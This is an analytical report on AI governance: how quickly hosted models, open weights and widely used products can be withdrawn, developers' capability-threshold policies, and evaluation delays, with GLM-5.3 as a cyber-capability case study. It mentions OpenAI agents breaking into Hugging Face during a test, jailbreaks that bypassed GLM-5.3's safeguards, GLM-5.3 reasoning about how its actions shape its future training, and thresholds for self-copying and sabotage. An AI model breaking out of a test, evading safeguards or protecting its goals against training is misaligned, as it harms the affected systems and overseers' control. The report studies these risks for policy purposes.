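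Peng and MacCarthy mostly describe different users. A small business that wants a cheap model will usually stop using one that has disappeared from the main sites, but an intelligence service will not. Other people, possibly many, fall between these two and would misuse a model if it were easy to find. GitHub told NTIA that publicly posted files are obscure by default and reach a wide audience only when platforms help people find them. A takedown soon after publication, before a model is well known, should therefore reverse much more of the release than one a year later.

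It is hard to say how much more. Casper and colleagues note that researchers often struggle to trace where open-weight models have spread or how they are used. If a prompt takedown stops most casual misuse but few determined groups, it might well prevent enough damage to justify immediate release in the milder version of the earlier worked example. Nothing suggests it could do so in the severe version if a few determined groups caused most of the damage.

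#### Limits on commercial hosting

Large models need expensive machines, which gives governments another point of control. In July 2026, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that it calls the largest open-weight system yet. Independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several measures, according to a briefing on China (2026) by the risk consultancy AKE Group. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them requires 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model requires more memory. At the same compression, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on one such chip.

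Most people who want to use Kimi K3 at a normal speed will therefore rent access from a company that runs it. In September 2026, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration was considering an order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

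A hosting ban would work best against companies that openly sell access to a banned model, because their customers must be able to find them. It would work less well against customers who rent servers and install the model themselves, since the cloud company may not know what they are running. Providers outside the United States could also keep hosting the model. MacCarthy regards these foreign providers as the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperating with China to solve it.

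Limits on commercial hosting could end most domestic use of a very large model within days and make large-scale misuse more expensive. If the model fits on one chip, they would achieve little more than a takedown does. Their advantage over a takedown also shrinks as chips improve and developers make smaller models more capable.

#### Export controls and chokepoints

An export control requires a licence to send an item abroad or give it to a foreign person. Once anyone in the world can download a file, such a rule can no longer restrict access to it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right "chokepoints", the narrow points people must pass through to use the technology.

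Governments have the clearest opportunity to control a model's weights before publication, while one company still holds them. A US rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law firm Perkins Coie pointed out that the rule did not cover open-weight models, and the Trump administration later declined to enforce it. Extending such a rule to weights that a company plans to publish would raise a constitutional question in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Those protections could delay an order to withhold weights, which is useful only if it arrives before publication.

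Once a model's weights are published, the best remaining points of control are chips and data centres, because they are physical and few companies supply the most advanced ones. Restricting them can limit how many copies of a large model a foreign group runs at once, but this works slowly because the chips the group already owns keep working. An August 2026 article in Just Security similarly accepts that export controls may gain time, but considers them unlikely to succeed where open-weight releases and developer networks have spread innovation around the world.

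Export controls are probably the least effective of the three remedies once a model is public. They are more useful for limiting what a hostile group could do with the next model and for protecting unpublished weights.

### A product in wide use

A developer can switch off a hosted model that many people rely on as quickly as Anthropic switched off Fable 5, but keeping it off can be hard, as OpenAI found in August 2025.

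OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. On 7 August 2025, it launched the model's successor, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. ChatGPT then had more than 700 million users, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman restores GPT-4o for plus subscribers after GPT-5 backlash* (2025). Many had grown used to GPT-4o's tone and complained that GPT-5 lacked its personality. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o, as MacRumors reported in *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025).

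In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised only to watch usage while deciding how long to offer older models. The following week, OpenAI made GPT-4o a standard option for every paying user and promised "plenty of notice" before removing it again, VentureBeat reported. The reversal came amid cancelled subscriptions, according to Ticong (2025). Altman called the abrupt removal "a mistake", according to *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT* (2025).

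OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove the model on 13 February, and it did so, 190 days after the first attempt. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model in August because some paying users needed more time to move important tasks, such as generating creative ideas, and preferred its style. By January, it considered the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 good enough to replace GPT-4o, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026).

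By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* (2026) puts this at roughly 800,000 people, which assumes about 800 million users in all. The percentage understates users' attachment to the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers and most of the people in the total could not have chosen it. Shortly before the retirement, some of those who could were building their own versions to avoid losing it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

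The retirement was also incomplete, because software companies could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. OpenAI also offered organisations that depended on older models temporary access to some of those models, according to its help page *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. These concessions made the change easier, but a regulator withdrawing a dangerous model could not safely allow all of them.

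OpenAI removed GPT-4o for commercial reasons and without being ordered to, so it was free to reverse its decision within a day. A company under a government order would not have that freedom, and its customers would complain to the officials and politicians behind the order instead. Users' dependence on a model mostly lengthens decision latency, because officials who expect an outcry will want stronger evidence before they act. It may also lead them to reverse a sound decision. The order to Anthropic was easier in this respect because, although Fable 5 had a vast potential audience, few people could have built their work or habits around it after three days.

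Giving users notice reduces the disruption but prolongs the danger. OpenAI gave its users 15 days' notice. If the Commerce Department had allowed Anthropic the same period, the effect latency would have been nearly eighty times longer. Having a good substitute ready in advance is better, because it reduces the disruption without delaying the withdrawal.

### The three releases compared

The entries for released weights are rough estimates, while the other two rows rest mainly on the Fable 5 and GPT-4o cases.

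| Release | Time to withdraw | Share recoverable | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model (Fable 5) | About 4 hours 38 minutes from order to cut-off, for one logged account | Nearly all future use; none of the help already given | About 18 days without the model for all users, including those the order did not target |
| Released weights | Hours or days for a cooperative site to remove them; existing copies remain indefinitely | Most casual use if the takedown is early, and more for very large models; little use by determined groups | Lawful users and researchers lose easy access, while those who ignore the ban keep theirs |
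| Product in wide use (GPT-4o) | Immediate, but reversed within a day; 190 days until the lasting removal from ChatGPT | Nearly all use in ChatGPT; use through the API continued | Cancelled subscriptions, disrupted work, upset users and the upkeep of an old model |

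## Capability thresholds and the step they are placed before

Nobody can recall published weights, so a monitor-then-act policy has to stop a dangerous model before its weights are published. The leading developers have written policies for this that consist of if-then commitments. Under each commitment, the developer delays a particular step until the protections are ready.

### How an if-then commitment works

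Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, uses the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, so a model that supplied it could greatly increase the number of people able to build such a weapon.

The threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A direct test would involve asking people with no relevant training to make and release the weapon with the model's help, then comparing them with a group working without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators look for substitutes. Volunteers can attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless organism. A human expert can also play the model over a chat channel, which shows where advice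 helps most. Evaluators can then turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. In 2024 most evaluators used even simpler tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology.

Answering such questions is much easier than guiding someone through building a weapon, so a model that does badly on them is probably harmless in this respect, but a good score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

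Once a model passes the tripwire, the developer may deploy it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice this probably means pausing development when tests suggest the tripwire is near, which leaves what Karnofsky calls a buffer.

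A developer that kept to the storage rule also could not publish the weights of any model past the tripwire, because terrorists could download them.

Karnofsky presents the commitment as a compromise. People who expect the dangerous ability to arrive soon get protections soon, while people who think it will never arrive have agreed to little more than some testing. The compromise depends on both sides believing the threshold will stay where it is.

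### The policies in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI adds a danger to this list only if it meets five criteria. One is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", so a late response could not put it right. Another is that the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

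Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A model reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, and must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

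*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from 2025, objects that the framework does not specify what level of assurance the safeguards must reach, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complains that the framework applies only to specific, measurable dangers that somebody has already named.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. The company assesses a new leading model before first deploying it outside Google, and assesses later versions if they are materially more capable. It also sets lower "alert thresholds", which should flag any model that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company must have safeguards in place before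 deploying it externally, but not before using it internally or developing it further. It must still protect the model's weights against theft.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by the AI itself, and automated research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them.

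Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks each signatory to define its own risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and to proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Code itself sets no capability level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the Code and California's AI law, but keeps the Preparedness Framework as their foundation.

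| Policy | What the developer measures | When | Safety margin | Step held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | During development and before deployment | No figure; a cautious upper estimate if the model may be hiding its ability | High: external deployment, and for cyberattacks large-scale internal use. Critical: further development |
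| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research | Before the first external deployment and after material gains | Alert thresholds below the critical levels; no figure | External deployment, and for automated research also high-risk internal use |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known and novel weapons, sabotage, automated AI research | Every 3–6 months, and when it deploys a significantly more capable model | No figure | None unconditionally; development and deployment in two cases that depend on rivals |
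| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers that each signatory defines | Before release, with lighter tests during development | An "appropriate" margin; no figure | Development, release or use, if the signatory finds the risk unacceptable |

None of these policies specifies a numerical safety margin, although Anthropic's first one did. In 2023 the company planned to test its models each time their effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and to keep a sixfold buffer below each threshold. A model that barely passed one test would therefore still have been short of the threshold at the next. Anthropic's account of its policy's history (2026) records that in 2024 the company admitted its tests in one area had not aimed to establish the buffer, because its methods could not predict it with confidence. The company dropped the figure. It had also finished one round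 of tests three days late, and responded by extending the maximum interval from three months to six so that evaluators would not have to rush.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of a dozen companies, none of them Chinese. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development in eight of the policies. Two of those eight companies, Meta and Nvidia, have published the weights of many models. When a developer publishes weights, theCHECK before publication is the last one that can prevent harm. Z.AI, which helped Concordia AI write a framework for open-weight models, ran its own safety evaluations of GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights.

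### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for cyberattacks in August 2026. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules.

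In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models added about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work required.

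The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model was past the threshold. Among other things, Astra had built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a single file. OpenAI also judged the safeguards good enough for release. In tests where people or programs tried to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and separate filters backed up those refusals. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026), 28 days after the first conclusion.

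The threshold led OpenAI to delay a valuable model, and the company acted when it could not rule out the danger instead of waiting for proof. But the framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and the company halted only the work that failed its new rules. It also wrote those rules, tested itself against them and declared that it had passed, all within four weeks. Because the 2025 framework did not specify the Critical safeguards, outsiders have no earlier standard to compare the new rules with.

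### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was well short of the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were in place. If the company could not put those safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk by other means until it could. Most readers took this as a promise to pause when necessary, which version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed.

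The policy explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on leading models.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite, gives further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The next set of safeguards would have had to keep out state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve such security in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much.

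The prospect of a pause also distorted the testing. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would have badly damaged Anthropic, with little public benefit if its rivals carried on. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but does not think that the company made unreasonable calls as a result. Still, any if-then commitment has a serious weakness when the company that interprets the test also bears the consequences, because a stronger promised response gives the company more reason to find that the model has not crossed the threshold.

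Another difficulty is the "grey zone", Karnofsky's term for when a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI's equivalent period for Astra lasted 26 days.

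Much of that difference probably comes from the type of capability being tested. A working attack on a real browser proves that a model can attack browsers, whereas nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model's weapons advice works. Developers may therefore remain unsure for longest about whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, although a released pathogen is among the hardest harms to reverse. When the evidence is uncertain, it also matters how disruptive the required precautions are. In May 2025 Anthropic had to add filters and tighten security, which it could do while continuing to develop and sell its models. A multi-year pause on the same evidence would have been much harder to justify to its staff and investors.

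Karnofsky also wrote in February that no leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's delays six months later are at least a partial counterexample, but they lasted only weeks and came after a break-in that gave the company its own reasons to improve security. The delays make short pauses more believable but don't show that any company would accept a long one.

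### Which thresholds come early enough

A model normally goes through development, internal use and hosted release before its weights are published, if they ever are. A threshold placed before any of these steps can prevent the weights from being published. But the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, and a model that acts on its own can do damage while its developer is still testing it, so a check just before release comes too late to prevent either.

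The policies' thresholds are best placed for publishing model weights, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both hold back external deployment, which includes publishing weights. However, Google DeepMind can accept weaker security for the weights if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Such a judgement could be correct, but only if it accounts for the value of waiting to learn more.

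The timing is less reliable for theft of model weights. OpenAI requires stronger security while it is developing a model that reaches its High capability threshold. Google DeepMind tests various versions during development, but the full assessment is mandatory only before the first external deployment, when the weights may already have been on its servers for months. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. That analysis can improve the protections only after internal use has begun.

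The Hugging Face break-in shows the danger of placing a threshold before the wrong step. The agents that broke in were running on models below OpenAI's Critical level, since Astra, the first model designated Critical, was not involved. The framework did not require OpenAI to stop developing those models. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was then using on its released products, and believes they would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company had adequate safeguards but had applied them at public release, while the danger arose during its own testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

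### When a rival has already crossed the line

A developer's restraint achieves less if people can get the same ability elsewhere, and each company has made some allowance for this.

OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company set conditions for relaxing its requirements. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

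Google DeepMind considers rival models when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if another public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. It applies the same reasoning to security, and may treat a model's protection as adequate if it matches how other companies protect similar models.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its rivals from the start, and they cover only models that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their protections, delaying if necessary.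 Neither promise covers a close rival with weak protections, the situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. In that case, it would have to explain in a Risk Report how it compares with its rivals. If the comparison played a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve the report. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

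Of these clauses, OpenAI's gives outsiders the most to check, because it includes a public announcement. But a promise to stay safer than a rival sets a low standard if the rival has almost no safeguards. If every company aims to be somewhat better than the worst one, the worst one determines how much protection the public gets.

The clauses also take little account of how the rival released its model. If the rival published its weights, the change is permanent, and holding back an equally capable hosted model may achieve little. But a rival's hosted model can disappear within hours, as Fable 5 did. A hosted release is therefore a much weaker reason for publishing weights, which a company cannot take back, than for loosening filters, which it can tighten again once the rival's model is gone.

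Common thresholds would reduce the need for such clauses. OpenAI proposed some around the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each agreed limit, and the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. It did not specify where the first limit should be or what a company must do to pass.

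### Redrawing the line

Some critics think the companies have already passed the thresholds that matter and have stopped recognising them. They propose "retroactive if-then commitments", in which a company works out what it would have promised several years ago and keeps that promise now. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause as soon as an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. The critics argue that models have since done these things or come close, and that a company should stop when a model looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it is definitely dangerous.

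Anthropic's revisions give this complaint some support. In 2024 the company decided that a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. In 2026 it redefined its threshold for automated research in April and July, and its threshold for novel weapons in May. In the July revision, it clarified that the research threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up the work but other factors kept overall progress constant. Anthropic conceded that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

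The timing also looks bad, though it proves little by itself. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached an earlier threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. Eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a rewrite. But Karnofsky had been pressing for Anthropic's change for about a year, and OpenAI said that it wanted to build on and extend its framework, having just added safeguards that the old version did not spell out.

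Karnofsky replies that a company cannot foresee which promises will still make sense. A rigid promise can help prevent wrong decisions, but if the company guessed incorrectly when making it, the promise makes it harder to do the right thing. Staff may then satisfy the wording of a rule they consider pointless while more useful safety work goes undone. Karnofsky also argues that a policy can work without the threat of a pause. Anthropic developed strong filters against weapons advice largely because it had publicly set itself that goal and failing would have been embarrassing. Under version 3, public goals and regular reports are meant to have the same effect.

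This argument is persuasive for goals such as better filters, where a company that chose badly can change course next year, but it is weaker for the thresholds themselves. The retroactive test also has a flaw, since people in 2020 knew less about which behaviour would be dangerous, and keeping every old threshold would preserve their mistakes. But a company that moves a threshold just as its model reaches it is setting its own limit when it has most to gain from leniency. This matters most when the next step is publishing the weights, which cannot be undone.

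A waiting period between changing a threshold and relying on the change would help outsiders judge whether the company revised it for good reasons or for convenience. Under Anthropic's policy, the company lists changes publicly and its board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

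## How long it takes to find out what a model can do

Every threshold depends on somebody finding out in time that a model has crossed it. Evaluation latency is the time it takes evaluators to get access to a model that has the capability, run tests, decide what the results mean, and tell someone with the authority to act.

Developers rarely announce when they finished training a model, so outsiders can seldom measure how long they waited for access. Some evaluators get access only after the developer has released the weights publicly, which cannot be undone. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that tests through a company's API might give different results.

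Z.ai published those weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and released it on 17 July. Besides running the tests, CAISI rebuilt a public benchmark to run in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and reproduced some of Z.ai's reported scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

Interpretation can take longer than testing, as it did for OpenAI with Astra and for Anthropic with biological weapons.

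| Part of the latency | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Until Z.ai published the weights |
| Testing and writing up | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 22 days |
| Settling what the results mean | OpenAI, Astra | 26 days |
| Settling what the results mean | Anthropic, biological weapons | More than nine months, without an answer |
| Making the finding public | OpenAI, Astra | 1 day |
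| Making the finding public | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 9 days |

A developer that tests its own model does not have to wait for access and can tell its managers at once. Outside evaluators are slower, but they have less reason to want a particular result.

### The GLM-5.3 hold

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company had the model attempt tasks in many different simulated workspaces, and a separate AI system graded the attempts. Some tasks rewarded the model for finding security flaws, so Z.ai expected it to get better at that. It also became much better at turning flaws into working attacks, which the company had not aimed for. Z.ai wrote in *GLM-5.3*, the model's description on Hugging Face, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

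On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced the model and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai also acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modified and used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

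The hold did not cover the whole family of models. While it lasted, Z.ai published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash.

Z.ai's announcement already showed that the large model was unusually capable. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, and that Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack from a known flaw, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

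The first outside assessment came from CAISI on 17 September, 20 days after the weights became public. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and added that the same techniques had failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

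Four more groups published findings in October:

- Apollo Research noticed that GLM-5.3 sometimes considers, without being prompted, how its actions will influence later training. A model with bad goals could use such reasoning to protect them, as Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, point out, although GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted.
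- The security company Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
- The research group Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on its index of cyber ability, and two weeks later published a test against real software. In that test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, as Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*.
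- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

| Evaluator | Published | Days after announcement | Days after weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 17 September | 34 | 20 |
| Anthropic | 29 September | 46 | 32 |
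| Apollo Research | 15 October | 62 | 48 |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (index) | 16 October | 63 | 49 |
| Irregular | 29 October | 76 | 62 |
| Epoch AI (Firefox) | 29 October | 76 | 62 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | 77 | 63 |

All seven findings came after the irreversible step, and four came at least seven weeks after it. Z.ai held the weights for 14 days. It would have had to hold them for 34 days to see the first finding and 77 days to see all seven.

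Of the late findings, the Firefox result would have been the most useful to someone deciding whether to publish. People can dispute what benchmark scores show about a model's abilities outside a test, but this result involved a browser with about 200 million users. CAISI, the Japanese institute and Epoch AI's index largely confirmed what Z.ai's own scores had suggested in August. Anthropic's result on safeguards was new, but it mattered most for people using the model through a hosted service, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

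During the hold, Epoch AI could have run a similar test on the August versions of Firefox, but not this exact test, because the versions it attacked did not exist yet. Each attempt lasted at most 48 hours, so running time accounts for little of the two months. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. With that work done, testing the next model should take days. Much of the delay in evaluating a model is preparation that evaluators can do before the model exists.

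Earlier findings might not have changed Z.ai's decision. The company announced an approximate publication date before it had finished its assessments, which suggests that it expected to publish whatever the results. A hold like this gives developers time to improve safeguards and gives defenders a short warning, but it is of little use for reconsidering whether to publish.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

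Outside tests of GLM-5.2 followed a similar order. Nine days after the weights appeared, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described evaluations by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. The British and American governments published theirs in July. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* rated GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model the institute had tested for cyberattacks, roughly level on short tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI, the American agency, agreed and also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

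These findings were fairly reassuring, so their lateness did little damage, but a worrying result would have arrived just as late. CAISI was quicker with GLM-5.3, publishing 20 days after the weights were released instead of 31. Even if it repeated that improvement, it would still publish after the end of a two-week hold that began with the announcement and gave it no early access.

Kimi K3 shows that governments can sometimes test an open-weight model before its weights are published. Moonshot AI released it as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, the US and UK institutes tested it together and published preliminary results. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same cyber tests and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. Eleven days were enough for this preliminary testing.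 The only thing evaluators could not do without the weights was test the model with its safeguards removed or after further training, which is how the most dangerous users would run it.

Moonshot published the weights anyway. The institutes had cut evaluation latency below the warning lead time, but a monitor-then-act policy also needs someone who can act on the finding.

### Why a test at release gives a lower bound

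A score records what one group of evaluators got from a model with certain tools in a limited time. Once the weights are public, other people can keep trying to get more from it for years and can train it further.

GLM-5.3 gives an unusually clear measurement of what further training can add, because it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai announced it 59 days after publishing GLM-5.2's weights. These are the company's own scores:

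| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.1 times |
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 2.2 times |
| ExploitGym (869 attack tasks, 2 hours each) | 29 solved | 105 solved | 3.6 times |
| ExploitGym (6 hours each) | 39 solved | 130 solved | 3.3 times |

A regulator who watched only CyberGym would have seen a modest improvement. The tests of building attacks, where GLM-5.2 had left much more room to improve, show that the model had changed considerably.

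CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 may have been entirely accurate, but the weights it assessed were already the starting point for a much more dangerous model. Anyone who had downloaded them could in principle have done the same training as Z.ai. That training took expertise, computing power and more simulated workspaces than Z.ai's developers could build by hand, so the company used AI agents to build them. A lone hacker is unlikely to repeat this, but another company or a government laboratory could.

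Better tools also make models more capable after release. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use other programs, break up a task and check its work. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a set of software problems by almost 40% over the best model in a minimal setup. The difference has since narrowed, perhaps because the problems had become too easy for the leading models.

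Security work shows the same effect. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports a test of how well AI systems find one common type of flaw in web software. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%, GLM-5.2 alone scored 39%, and Anthropic's coding tool scored 28% and 37% in two configurations. The systems used different models, so the tools explain only part of the gap. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the Firefox developers' recent success in finding bugs with AI to more capable models and to the developers' own much better techniques for directing them.

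Even small changes to a test can affect a model's score. CAISI found that maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Raising the time limit on ExploitGym from two hours to six let GLM-5.3 solve 24% more tasks and Mythos 5 solve 36% more. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models it tested because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

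In these examples, longer runs and better tools typically added about a quarter to a half, while a further round of training at least doubled the ability to build attacks. A safety margin that allows only for better prompts and tools would therefore have been much too small for GLM-5.2.

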